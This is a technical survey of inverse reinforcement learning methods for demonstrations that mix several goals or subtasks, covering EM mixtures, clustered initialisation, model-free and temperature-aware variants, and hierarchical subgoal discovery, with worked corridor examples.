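# Learning layered and context-dependent rewards from demonstrations of mixed goals

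## Inverse reinforcement learning and the problem of pooled goals

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from its recorded behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores situations and actions, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. IRL starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. It suits tasks that people can show more easily than they can specify, such as driving. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the field to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell. The largest published application they know of is at Google Maps, where a team fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

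Most IRL methods assume that one fixed reward explains all the behaviour in a dataset, which is often false. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver who is trying to reach the store safely one day and rushing to a meeting on another. If both trips go into one dataset with no record of which was which, the demonstrations are pooled, and there is no single reward for the method to find.

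### The standard model

IRL describes the demonstrator's world as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $T(s' \mid s,a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the discounted reward it collects on average:

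$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. A demonstration is a trajectory, the recorded sequence of the demonstrator's states and actions. In IRL, we are given all of this except $r$, and we look for an $r$ that makes the demonstrations sensible. Many rewards do, including one that is zero everywhere. To keep the search manageable, many methods write the reward as a weighted sum of features, $r(s,a) = \theta^{\top}\phi(s,a)$, and learn only the weights $\theta$. The features $\phi$ might include road type or distance to a wall.

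Real demonstrators slip. If the model allowed only perfect choices, one wrong turn would rule out the correct reward, so IRL usually assumes a Boltzmann policy, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and acts sensibly afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how reliably it picks the better action. If the agent chooses between two actions whose $Q$ values differ by 2, it picks the better one 88% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 73% of the time when $\beta = 0.5$, the setting Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used.

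Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the randomness to model suboptimal actions as mistakes. Rawat and Rust explain that economists get the same formula from an agent who makes no mistakes but responds to things the observer can't see. The economists' reading is more useful here because a hidden goal is also something the observer can't see. But their standard model redraws the unseen influences at every step, so it can't represent a goal that persists, such as reaching the left end of a corridor several steps away.

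The other workhorse is the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It assigns a probability to each whole trajectory $\tau$:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An extra unit of total reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely, and trajectories with equal reward are equally likely. The formula comes from a matching requirement. Many distributions over trajectories have the same average feature counts as the demonstrations; the maximum-entropy principle picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preferences beyond the match. Fitting is correspondingly simple. The algorithm compares the demonstrators' average feature counts with those the current reward predicts, nudges the weights to shrink the gap, and stops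 when the gap closes.

The two models can predict different behavior. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. A Boltzmann policy built on ordinary $Q$ values splits its choices evenly at each junction, so it takes the lone route half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

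The trajectory formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. Gleave and Toyer warn against extending it to random outcomes by multiplying in the transition probabilities. In their example, an agent can take a safe path to a reward of 1 or a shortcut that yields 1 or −100 with equal probability. The modified formula treats the lucky outcome as if the agent could choose it, subtracting only $\log 2$ from its reward, and so can predict that the agent will gamble. The proper extension, maximum *causal* entropy, counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. It again gives a Boltzmann policy, with $Q$ values that account for the randomness of future choices.

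### One reward fitted to two goals

In a simple example, a corridor has seven cells, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right, with a goal at each end. Ten people start in the middle, in cell 4, and take three steps each. Five want to reach the left end and five the right, and they all walk straight to the end they want. Nobody recorded which end each person wanted.

Three steps, each left or right, make eight possible walks, and the demonstrators used two of them. We can fit a single maximum-entropy reward to these demonstrations, assuming first that the reward is a weight times the person's position, counted from −3 at the left end to +3 at the right. A walk to the right passes through +1, +2 and +3 and scores 6 on this feature, a walk to the left scores −6, and the average over the ten people is zero. The fit has to match that average, which it does with a weight of zero. The learned reward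 is therefore zero everywhere, all eight walks are equally likely, and an agent following it reaches neither end three times out of four. The optimisation worked correctly, but the method matches only the average score, in which the two goals cancel.

A richer reward that gives each end its own weight can closely match the demonstrations but still mispredict what people do from other starting points. Fitting raises both weights together, and with both at 5, each straight walk has probability 0.49, almost exactly how often people took it. But this reward describes an agent who doesn't care which end it reaches, and none of the ten people was like that. If a person who wants the right end starts in cell 2, the model wrongly predicts a left turn. With any discounting, an agent that values both ends equally goes left because the left end is one step away and the right end is five.

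A reward that falls off at a fixed rate with the squared distance from one target cell also fails. The best-fitting target is cell 4, in the middle, so an agent free to stand still would stay in a cell that nobody was heading for. If the pool is uneven, with six people heading for the right end and four for the left, the separate-weights fit gives the right end a weight only 0.41 higher than the left, but an agent that maximises this reward still goes right every time.

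This is a worry for AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to pursue what people want. IRL is attractive for alignment because people can rarely write down what they want as a reward function. But human behaviour mixes goals and depends on circumstances. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2009) treats it as "a structured sequence of context-sensitive decisions". A system that infers one reward from such behaviour and then optimises it may impose the majority's goal on everyone, or settle on a compromise that nobody wants. Optimising such a reward is worse than using it to make mediocre predictions, because the system then follows a slight preference in the reward as a firm rule.

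One reward function would be enough if it took the context as an input. The context is whatever determines which reward the demonstrator is pursuing at a given step. In the corridor, the context is "wants left" or "wants right", and the problem is that the data don't record it.

### Four situations

How to recover the missing context depends on when it can change and on whether anyone recorded it.

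Often the goal stays fixed within each demonstration and differs only between demonstrations, as with the ten people in the corridor. Choi and Kim explicitly make this assumption in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, where the demonstrations are not labeled by agent and the number of agents is unknown. They add that one person's reward may change with the situation, so the problem can arise even with a single demonstrator. Assuming a fixed reward within each demonstration helps because every step is then evidence about the same reward. The task is to sort whole demonstrations into groups and fit a reward to each group.

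In other data, every demonstration goes through the same subtasks in the same order. *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) uses parallel parking as its running example, where the driver first pulls up and then backs in. The car needs different actions at similar positions depending on the stage of the manoeuvre, so a policy based only on position and heading cannot park it properly. The corridor equivalent would be a key at the left end that opens a door at the right. Everyone would cross cell 4 twice, leftwards without the key and rightwards with it. The analyst has to find where one subtask ends and the next begins, but does not have to sort the demonstrations, because they are all alike.

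The goal may also change partway through a demonstration, and at different moments in different demonstrations. For example, someone might head for the left end, change their mind in cell 2, and turn round. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) models such behaviour with $K$ rewards, one for each intention. At each step the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann policy for the current intention, which switches according to a Markov chain, so the next intention depends only on the present one. Because the context can change from step to step, sorting whole demonstrations into groups would still pool different goals within each group.

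Finally, the context is sometimes labelled. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues point out that the problem then splits into separate IRL problems, one per label. The contexts can also share reward weights. Ziebart and colleagues modelled 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from over 100,000 miles of GPS traces, which showed each trip's destination. They gave every trip its own end state but learned one set of weights, on features such as road type, speed and turns, for all trips. Sharing weights is sensible if a driver's dislike of left turns doesn't depend on the passenger's destination, and wasteful or misleading otherwise.

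A method that sorts whole demonstrations into groups would put all the key-and-door walks in one group and fit a single reward to them. That reward would wrongly imply that every demonstrator values both goals.

### Mixtures and options

The usual tool for unlabelled contexts is a mixture model fitted by expectation-maximisation (EM); Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, call it the popular framework for the problem. A mixture model says that each demonstration came from one of $K$ contexts, that context $k$ has a share $\rho_k$ of the data, and that each context has its own reward weights $\theta_k$. If the contexts were known, fitting the rewards would be ordinary IRL, and if the rewards were known, Bayes' rule would give the contexts. Neither is known, so EM guesses and alternates. In the version by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, the first step computes each context's responsibility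 for each demonstration, the probability that this context produced it:

$$z_{ik} = \frac{\rho_k \prod_{(s,a)\in \tau_i} \pi_{\theta_k}(a \mid s)}{\sum_{j} \rho_j \prod_{(s,a)\in \tau_i} \pi_{\theta_j}(a \mid s)}$$

The second step refits each reward by IRL on all the demonstrations, weighted by these responsibilities, and sets each $\rho_k$ to the average responsibility of context $k$. Then the cycle repeats.

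This works quickly in the corridor. The reward is again a weight times position, for which the best single weight was zero, but the maximum-entropy model now has two contexts, with weak starting weights of 0.1 and −0.1. The first context starts with a responsibility of 0.77 for each walk to the right. Refitting raises its weight to about 0.27 and its responsibility to 0.96, and after one more round the responsibility is above 0.999. The starting weights must differ, because if they were equal, every responsibility would stay at one half and the two contexts would remain identical.

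Babeş-Vroman and colleagues then use the fitted contexts for a new person. They apply Bayes' rule to what the person has done so far and act on the average of the rewards, weighted by the resulting probabilities. In an evenly split corridor, that average treats the two ends alike until the person moves, just as the pooled reward does. But someone who starts in cell 2 and steps right is still nearer the left end, so an assistant with the pooled reward would steer them back. An assistant with the mixture would take the step as a sign that they want the right end and help them get there.

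Tasks with subtasks call for options. An option is a policy that an agent follows for a while. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, define it as a triple $\langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta\rangle$. The initiation set $\mathcal{I}$ lists the states where the option may start, $\pi$ chooses actions while it runs, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that it stops on reaching state $s$ (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the Boltzmann policy). For example, "walk to the right end" is an option that may start anywhere, always steps right, and stops with certainty in cell 7. A higher-level policy picks which option to run, so a task with hundreds of small steps can require only a few decisions. An option describes behaviour and its definition contains no reward, so two people could run the same option for different reasons.

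### How researchers score a learned reward

Two measures recur in this literature, and they answer different questions. The expected value difference (EVD) is the value lost, under the true reward, by following the policy that the learned reward recommends. Writing $r$ for the true reward, $\hat r$ for the learned one, and $\pi^*_r$ for the best policy under $r$, the definition that Choi and Kim use comes to

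$$\text{EVD} = V_{r}(\pi^*_{r}) - V_{r}(\pi^*_{\hat r})$$

where the subscript on $V$ says which reward does the scoring. Take the person in cell 2 who wants the right end, worth 1 to them, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a walk that ends at whichever end it reaches first. The best policy arrives on the fifth step and earns $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. The pooled reward with equal ends recommends going left, which earns this person nothing, so the EVD is 0.66. For a neighbour who wants the left end it is zero.

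EVD measures what one cares about, but both of its terms include the true reward. Researchers can therefore compute it only where they wrote that reward themselves, which in practice means for simulations and not for real people such as taxi drivers. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021), for example, reports average EVD on three simulated grid worlds.

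For real data, the standard substitute is held-out log-likelihood, the log probability that a model fitted to some of the demonstrations assigns to the rest. Testing on separate demonstrations matters because adding rewards cannot worsen the best possible fit to the data used for fitting. Ziebart and colleagues report an average log probability of −6.85 per taxi path for the maximum-entropy model and −7.91 for a Boltzmann model of individual turns, which makes a typical path nearly three times as probable under the first. It is unclear whether these scores come from held-out paths, because the table's caption refers to withheld paths and the text to the training set.

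Likelihood can be computed without knowing the true reward, but it can miss the error that matters. In the corridor, the single reward based on position gives each new walk from cell 4 a log probability of −2.08, and the two-context mixture raises this to −0.69. But the single reward with equal weights on both ends also scores −0.69, because it too predicts that half the walks go each way. More data from cell 4 would not distinguish these two models, even though the equal-weight reward would send the person in cell 2 to the wrong end. Telling them apart requires walks that start near one end and go all the way to the other.

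## Sorting whole demonstrations by goal

If every demonstrator keeps one goal from start to finish, the only missing information is one label per demonstration. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues look for the rewards and shares that make the whole pool most probable when nobody knows the labels:

$$\log L = \sum_{i}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau_i}\pi_{\theta_k}(a\mid s)$$

The inner sum runs over contexts because any of them might have produced demonstration $\tau_i$. The formula omits the transition probabilities because they are the same in every context and so don't affect which context is more likely.

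The sum inside the logarithm ties all the rewards together and makes $L$ awkward to maximise directly. EM gets round this by holding the responsibilities $z_{ik}$ fixed while it maximises

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{k} z_{ik}\Big[\log\rho_k+\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau_i}\log\pi_{\theta_k}(a\mid s)\Big]$$

This expression is a sum of terms, one for the shares and one for each reward, so EM can update the shares and refit each reward separately. Each reward's term is the log-likelihood of an ordinary one-goal IRL problem in which demonstration $i$ has weight $z_{ik}$.

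Babeş-Vroman and colleagues solve each weighted problem by gradient ascent. They plan under the current reward, compute the probability of the demonstrated actions under the resulting policy, and adjust the reward's weights to raise that probability. Each adjustment requires planning again, so refitting the rewards takes most of the computing time. If each refit improves its weighted score, the likelihood of the pooled demonstrations cannot fall from one round to the next.

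### One round in the corridor

Suppose two of the ten people in the corridor now make mistakes. Four people walk straight right and four walk straight left. One takes two steps right and one left, and another takes two steps left and one right. Let the reward be $\theta$ for a step right and $-\theta$ for a step left, so that with $\beta = 1$ the chance of stepping right is the same at every step. We start one context at $\theta = 1.10$, which makes that chance 0.9, and the other at $-1.10$, which makes it 0.1. Each context starts with a share of one half.

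Three steps right have probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$ in the first context and $0.1^3 = 0.001$ in the second, so the first context's responsibility is 0.999. A walk with two steps right and one left, whatever their order, has probability $0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.081$ in the first context and $0.1^2 \times 0.9 = 0.009$ in the second, which lowers the responsibility to 0.9. The responsibility also depends on the shares. If only one person in five wanted the right end, it would drop to 0.69 for this mixed walk.

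When we refit, both shares stay at one half because the data are symmetrical. The rightward context has a weighted total of 15 steps, of which 13.9 are to the right, so its chance of stepping right rises to 0.926 and its $\theta$ to 1.26. After further rounds, the chance settles at 0.928. If we had known the labels, we would have counted 14 steps to the right out of 15 and got 0.933. The gap remains because each mixed walk still counts a little towards the wrong goal.

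Adding more people would not make the mixed walk easier to classify, because its three steps are the only evidence about that person. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) found the same in *TRAIL-IRL*, using simulations on an 8-by-10 grid. Increasing the number of ten-step demonstrations from 50 to 300 improved the learned rewards but hardly improved the sorting, while making the demonstrations longer improved both.

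### The original experiments

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tried the procedure on a 5-by-5 grid with puddles. They had 12 demonstrations, five from a walker who avoids the puddles and seven from one who ignores them. They allowed five contexts and got two distinct policies plus three copies. One path could have come from either walker, and after one round of EM it had a reasonable 0.3 probability of belonging to the puddle-avoider. *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) focuses on such shared demonstrations.

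The other experiment used a simulated highway. A person drove in four styles, either hitting or avoiding other cars and either avoiding the verge or ignoring it. The researchers fitted six contexts in ten rounds, then gave the system a new stretch of driving by the "student", who avoids collisions but doesn't mind going off the road. Acting on the mixture earned more of the student's reward than learning from the new stretch alone or pooling all the data as if one driver had produced it. The researchers also tried seven learning methods in the refitting step. The two that maximise likelihood worked best, as expected, since the step calls for maximising likelihood.

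These tests are small, and the highway results cover only one of the four drivers. Still, the tests show that the procedure can work from random starting rewards, at least when there are spare contexts.

### Why the starting point matters

EM only ever climbs. It reaches a point where no small change helps, and a much better solution may lie elsewhere.

Suppose a square has two exits close together in the east and one in the west, and three contexts are fitted to people's walks. A random start may leave one context covering both eastern exits while the other two share the western one. If each step of an eastbound walk is nine times as probable under the eastern context as under the western ones, a ten-step walk is about 3.5 billion times as probable. The western contexts then get practically no responsibility for eastbound walks, so those walks have almost no effect on their next refit, and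 both contexts stay in the west. Long demonstrations make sorting easier once the rewards are roughly right, but they also make it harder to recover from a bad start like this one.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016) proved in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* that such traps exist for Gaussian mixtures, which model data as several bell-shaped clusters. They built well-separated clusters that trap EM in just this arrangement, even with unlimited data. If each of $M$ centres starts at a random data point, EM ends at a bad solution with probability at least $1 - e^{-cM}$ for some constant $c$. The number of restarts needed can therefore grow exponentially with the number of clusters. The theorem doesn't give a useful figure for three clusters, and it is an analogy here because it concerns bell curves, not rewards.

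The analogy also suggests which errors to look for. The k-means algorithm repeatedly assigns points to the nearest of $K$ centres and moves each centre to the average of its points. *Structures of Spurious Local Minima in k-means* (2020) shows that when clusters are well separated, the algorithm gets stuck essentially only by merging some clusters and duplicating others. *Local Minima Structures in Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) proves a similar result for Gaussian mixtures. These bad solutions are still partly right, since they locate some of the true groups.

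### Starting from clusters

Snoswell and colleagues propose choosing EM's starting point by sorting the demonstrations before learning any rewards. Their method, LiMIIRL, represents each demonstration as a vector $\phi(\tau)$, the discounted sum of the features along it. It runs k-means on these vectors and uses each cluster's size as its starting share. The starting rewards can come from fitting an ordinary IRL reward to each cluster. They can also be set with less computation by using each cluster's average feature vector as the weights, which is reasonable because the maximum-entropy model gives high probability to trajectories whose features line up with the weights. EM then proceeds as before.

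In the corridor, the feature is steps right minus steps left, and k-means easily separates the values 3 and 1 from −1 and −3. Fitting a reward to the right-hand cluster gives a 0.933 chance of stepping right, close to the final 0.928. Using the cluster average, 2.6, as the weight instead gives 0.994, which is too high, so EM has to lower it.

The method requires demonstrations of different goals to have different features. Snoswell and colleagues compare two trajectories by the dot product of their feature vectors, which is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. A typical trajectory's dot product with any other typical trajectory in its group must be at least a margin $d$ higher than its dot product with any trajectory from another group. The typical trajectories must also lie close together. Some trajectories may be atypical, like the mixed walks, but they must make up less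 than half of each group and must not be too misleading. Subtracting the average feature vector from each demonstration's feature vector can help, without changing the best maximum-entropy reward.

If k-means also puts at most a fraction $\delta$ of each cluster in the wrong place, a theorem limits how much the responsibilities change in the next round of EM. For the cluster-average start, the average total change per demonstration is at most

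$$\epsilon = 2\delta + (1-\delta)\,\frac{2(K-1)}{b+K-1}$$

where $b$ grows exponentially with the margin. With three contexts, 2% misplaced and $b = 100$, $\epsilon$ is about 0.08, on a scale where the largest possible change is 2.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Responsibilities that barely change show that EM has nearly stopped, but EM also stops at bad solutions. For example, two identical contexts in the corridor would pass the test perfectly, because EM never separates them. The start is good if k-means found roughly the right groups, but k-means can itself merge and duplicate clusters, so it is worth running several times.

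### Scoring a set of rewards

To test the method, Snoswell and colleagues needed to compare a set of learned rewards with a set of true ones. The sets may differ in size, and the order of the contexts is arbitrary. Their generalised expected value difference (GEVD) finds the cheapest way to pair them up:

$$\text{GEVD}=\min_{w\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,\text{EVD}(r_i,\hat r_j),\qquad \sum_j w_{ij}=\rho_i,\quad \sum_i w_{ij}=\hat\rho_j$$

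Here $w_{ij}$ is how much of true context $i$ we match to learned context $j$. In the corridor, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a goal worth 1, a person in cell 4 who goes to the wrong end loses 0.81. If people split evenly but the learned shares are 0.6 and 0.4, a tenth of the population gets the wrong reward and the GEVD is 0.081. If both learned contexts lead to the right-hand end, the GEVD is 0.405. Duplicate contexts don't raise the GEVD provided their shares add up correctly, so the three copies in the puddle experiment would not raise it. Like EVD, GEVD requires the true rewards.

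The main test was ElementWorld, a grid with lanes of three elements such as water, dirt and grass. Each demonstrator receives a penalty of 1 for crossing a cell of its preferred element and 10 for crossing any other. One move in ten does not go as intended. The researchers generated 100 such worlds, with 100 demonstrations in each, and set the number of goals to three for every method. Lower is better in every column, and a clustering error of 0 means perfect sorting.

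| Starting point | Rounds of EM | Seconds | Held-out negative log-likelihood | Clustering error | GEVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 137 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Clusters, average features as weights | 5.1 | 22 | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| Clusters, fitted rewards | 3.4 | 33 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True labels supplied | – | – | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

Starting from clusters did about as well as knowing the labels. The clustering error fell by about 77% (the paper's text says 90%, which doesn't match its own table). Random starts sorted people worse and learned worse rewards than clustered starts, but the difference in likelihood was well within the margins of error of about 0.7. This is a concern for the usual advice to run EM many times and keep the run with the highest likelihood. That approach deals with the traps Jin and colleagues describe, where the likelihood can be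 far lower, but it is less reliable when good and bad rewards predict almost equally well.

More random movement made the groups harder to tell apart and hurt every method, though k-means starts generally still did better than the others. A softer clustering method, which lets a demonstration belong partly to several clusters, did worse, especially when some goals were rare.

Snoswell and colleagues also fitted a model with three contexts to taxi trips in Porto, on a map of 292,604 road segments. Starting from clusters with fitted rewards took 68 minutes, compared with 198 for random starts. Starting from cluster averages took 243 minutes, which they attribute to driving styles that overlap heavily in the features. All three starting methods predicted held-out trips about equally well and mostly found similar rewards, so the demonstrated benefit on real data is speed. Nobody knows the drivers'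 true goals, so the experiment cannot show whether the rewards improved.

### Learning without a model of the world

All of this assumes that we can plan under each candidate reward, which requires a model of how actions change the world. *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues, 2020) avoids planning by working from the demonstrator's trade-offs. If someone is already behaving as well as possible, a tiny change in their policy should not change their reward.

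For example, a driver who cares about fuel and time could save two units of fuel by driving slightly slower, but the trip would take one minute longer. If the driver's present speed is the best one, these effects must cancel, so a minute is worth two units of fuel. If the weights add up to one, fuel has a weight of 1/3 and time has a weight of 2/3.

Ramponi and colleagues do this for many features and policy parameters at once. They fit a policy that imitates the demonstrator, then use the same demonstrations to estimate a matrix $J$, which records how the total of each feature would change if each policy parameter changed slightly. They then look for non-negative weights $\omega$ that sum to one and bring $J\omega$ as close to zero as possible. Because the estimate of $J$ is noisy, their method, $\Sigma$-GIRL, allows more error in the entries that are estimated less precisely. When only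 one set of weights fits and the size of the noise is known, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations.

The fit also gives a likelihood for each demonstrator's data under any reward, which EM needs to compute responsibilities. But the procedure sorts people rather than single demonstrations. It requires the number of goals, a record of who produced each demonstration, and several demonstrations per person to estimate the noise, so it could not sort ten anonymous walks in a corridor.

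When those records exist, $\Sigma$-GIRL is much faster than the method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues. On a puddle grid with continuous movement and five demonstrations per person, it took 1.3 seconds rather than 61. It also sorted people more accurately, though the comparison isn't quite even because the older method had to work with actions rounded to a few discrete choices. The most useful result came from two people who both avoided the puddles, one by going up first and the other by going down. The upward demonstrations alone did not yield the right reward, but grouping the two people did. People who act differently can share a goal, and combining their data shows which parts of their behaviour the goal explains.

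A test on 14 Twitter accounts is harder to judge. Ramponi and colleagues modelled each account's decisions about whether to retweet, assuming that users see 1% of the posts from accounts they follow. When the accounts were divided into three groups, the group most drawn to popular posts contained a bot, a company and two HR managers. This grouping is plausible, but the test included only 14 accounts and had no record of anyone's motives, so it illustrates the method without showing that it is accurate.

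### Carelessness that looks like a different goal

Most of these mixtures give every context the same $\beta$, which assumes everyone is equally reliable at choosing good actions. If one person walks right with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.7, the corridor model fits weights of 2.30 and 0.42. It may then infer two contexts even though both people have the same goal and one is careless.

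The ten walks with mistakes have a second explanation of this kind. In the two-context fit, everyone has a goal and steps the wrong way 7% of the time. Alternatively, 73% of people walk flawlessly to one end or the other and 27% wander at random. Under both accounts, each straight walk has probability 0.4 and each of the six mixed walks has probability 1/30, so no number of three-step walks from the middle could distinguish the accounts. Longer walks could, because a wanderer keeps wandering while a careless person mostly corrects the mistake.

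Zhu and colleagues address this by giving each demonstration both a reward and a temperature, $1/\beta$, where a higher temperature means more random choices. They fix the scale of the rewards because doubling the reward and the temperature together leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. In simulations with two rewards and two temperatures, their model predicted held-out behaviour better than a mixture of four rewards with one shared temperature. The gain in log-likelihood was about 0.002 per action, enough to make a 1,000-step demonstration almost nine times as probable. Their model was expected to do better because it had generated the data.

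Their application to white storks is more persuasive. They fitted 140 autumn tracks from 79 birds, using location and whether a bird stayed put. A criterion that penalises extra parameters selected four rewards and three temperatures, and it favoured several temperatures whatever the number of rewards. The birds in one south-westward group were on average 0.17 years old, compared with 2.40 for those that tended to stay in the north. Age wasn't used in the fitting, so this difference is independent evidence that the groups are meaningful, which the taxi and Twitter studies lack. It doesn't prove that the rewards are correct. Zhu and colleagues show that long enough demonstrations determine the rewards and temperatures, but for this model their theorem guarantees it only for tracks of at least 189,431 steps. The stork tracks averaged 74, though tracks shorter than the theorem requires may be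 enough.

### Choosing a method and spotting failure

The mixture of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues suits a small world with known dynamics and anonymous demonstrations. LiMIIRL is a way of initialising that mixture, so a clustered start is worth including among several random ones. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) mentions a study that grouped students this way using 17 discrete features, and warns that the approach does not extend to large continuous state spaces. In such spaces, $\Sigma$-GIRL is the better option if each demonstration is labelled with its demonstrator. When some demonstrators are much more careful than others and the demonstrations are long, separate temperatures justify the extra parameters. All of these methods take $K$ as given, although Zhu and colleagues compare candidate values; other methods infer it from the data. Mone, Oliehoek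 and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, group demonstrations by learned summaries of behaviour before fitting any reward, partly because joint fitting makes it hard to tell whether the sorting or the reward learning went wrong.

When a context merges different goals, its policy often looks random even though the people in it behave consistently. For example, a single context fitted to the ten walks steps right half the time. That policy would produce a straight walk one time in four, but eight of the ten walks are straight. Splitting the context in two and running EM again directly tests whether it has merged different goals.

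An empty context has a share close to zero. If a context explains every demonstration poorly, its responsibilities fall, which lowers its share and then lowers its responsibilities again. Its reward then reflects the starting values more than the data, so it isn't good evidence of a rare preference. A real but rare goal also has a small share, but it has a few demonstrations with responsibilities near 1.

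Different starts can also give different answers. The numbering of contexts is arbitrary, so the analyst should match contexts across runs before comparing which demonstrations are grouped together and which actions are best under each reward. If one run has a clearly higher likelihood, the analyst should keep it. If the likelihoods are nearly equal but the groups differ, the data are not enough to choose between them, and longer demonstrations or an outside variable such as the storks' ages will help more than further restarts.

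Computing the responsibilities separately for the two halves of each demonstration is also useful. If the first half clearly belongs to one context and the second to another, the demonstrator changed goals or moved on to another subtask, so no single label is right for the whole demonstration.

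## Finding subtasks with Gaussian mixtures

When every demonstration goes through the same subtasks, each step lacks a label for the subtask it belongs to. Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning (HIRL), which Krishnan and colleagues illustrate with parallel parking, infers these labels before it learns a reward. It finds places where the demonstrators consistently change how they move and treats them as subgoals, which are regions of states that end a subtask when reached. It then fits a reward that depends on which subgoals the demonstrator has already reached.

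### From changes in motion to subgoals

HIRL starts by turning each state and action into a vector of features $x_t$, such as a car's position and heading. It assumes that during subtask $i$ the features follow a linear rule with some noise $w_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = A_i x_t + w_t$$

The matrix $A_i$ changes when the next subtask begins. A person would produce roughly this pattern by steering steadily towards one target until they got close enough, then steering towards another.

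Estimating the matrices would take a lot of data, so HIRL looks only for the moments when they change. It cuts the demonstrations into short overlapping windows, pools them, and fits a Gaussian mixture. If the states in one subtask follow a Gaussian distribution, a linear rule makes the pairs $(x_t, x_{t+1})$ Gaussian too, so each rule gets its own cluster. HIRL assigns every window to its most likely cluster and marks a transition wherever consecutive windows belong to different clusters.

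In the corridor with a key at the left end and a door at the right, someone who starts in cell 4 visits cells 4, 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Pairs of consecutive positions reveal the two subtasks, but single positions don't, because cells 2, 3 and 4 occur in both. The second number is one lower than the first in (4, 3), (3, 2) and (2, 1), and one higher from (1, 2) onwards. The two sets of pairs lie on separate lines, and the switch happens in cell 1, where the key is.

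Real recordings contain many false transitions, so HIRL fits a second mixture to the transition points from all the demonstrations. Points close together in place and time form a cluster with mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$, and the subgoal is the ellipsoid around it:

$$\rho_i = \{x : (x-\mu_i)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1}(x-\mu_i)\le z_\alpha\}$$

The constant $z_\alpha$ sets how close to the subgoal counts as reaching it. Both mixtures use a Dirichlet process prior, which favours few clusters but always leaves some probability for a new one, so nobody has to choose the number of subtasks in advance.

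The same group developed this procedure, transition-state clustering, for recordings of robotic surgery. *Transition state clustering* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with a ball that falls and bounces. Noise can look like a change of direction almost anywhere in a single recording, but the real bounce happens at the same height in every recording. The method found the bounce in four of five very noisy recordings.

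Their version clusters the transitions by position, then by sensor readings, and finally by time. The last step matters when a movement passes the same point twice, as in a figure of eight. It then discards any cluster with transitions from fewer than 80% of the demonstrations. A later variant, *Task segmentation based on transition state clustering for surgical robot assistance* (2024), clusters by visual features before it uses motion.

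On 67 recordings of surgical exercises, transition-state clustering found 83% of the transitions that human experts had marked in needle passing and 73% of those in suturing. That is respectable for a method that learns without labelled segments, although it did use the researchers' hand annotations of when the robot grasped the needle and when the needle pierced the tissue.

### Remembering what has been done

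Finding the subgoals isn't enough to define a usable reward. Krishnan and colleagues show this with a grid that has two goals joined by a narrow passage. The agent earns the second reward only if it has already visited the first goal, so it has to cross the passage in one direction and later in the other. A policy based only on the agent's position can't do both.

In the corridor, the best move from cell 4 depends on whether the agent has the key. Suppose the key is worth 1, the door is worth 1 once the agent has the key, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Without the key, going left reaches the key on the third step and the door on the ninth, for a value of $0.9^2 + 0.9^8 \approx 1.24$. Stepping right first adds two steps and lowers the value to 1.00. With the key, going right is worth 0.81 and stepping left first only 0.66. An agent that sees only its cell number and always goes left in cells 2 to 4 collects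 the key and then moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever.

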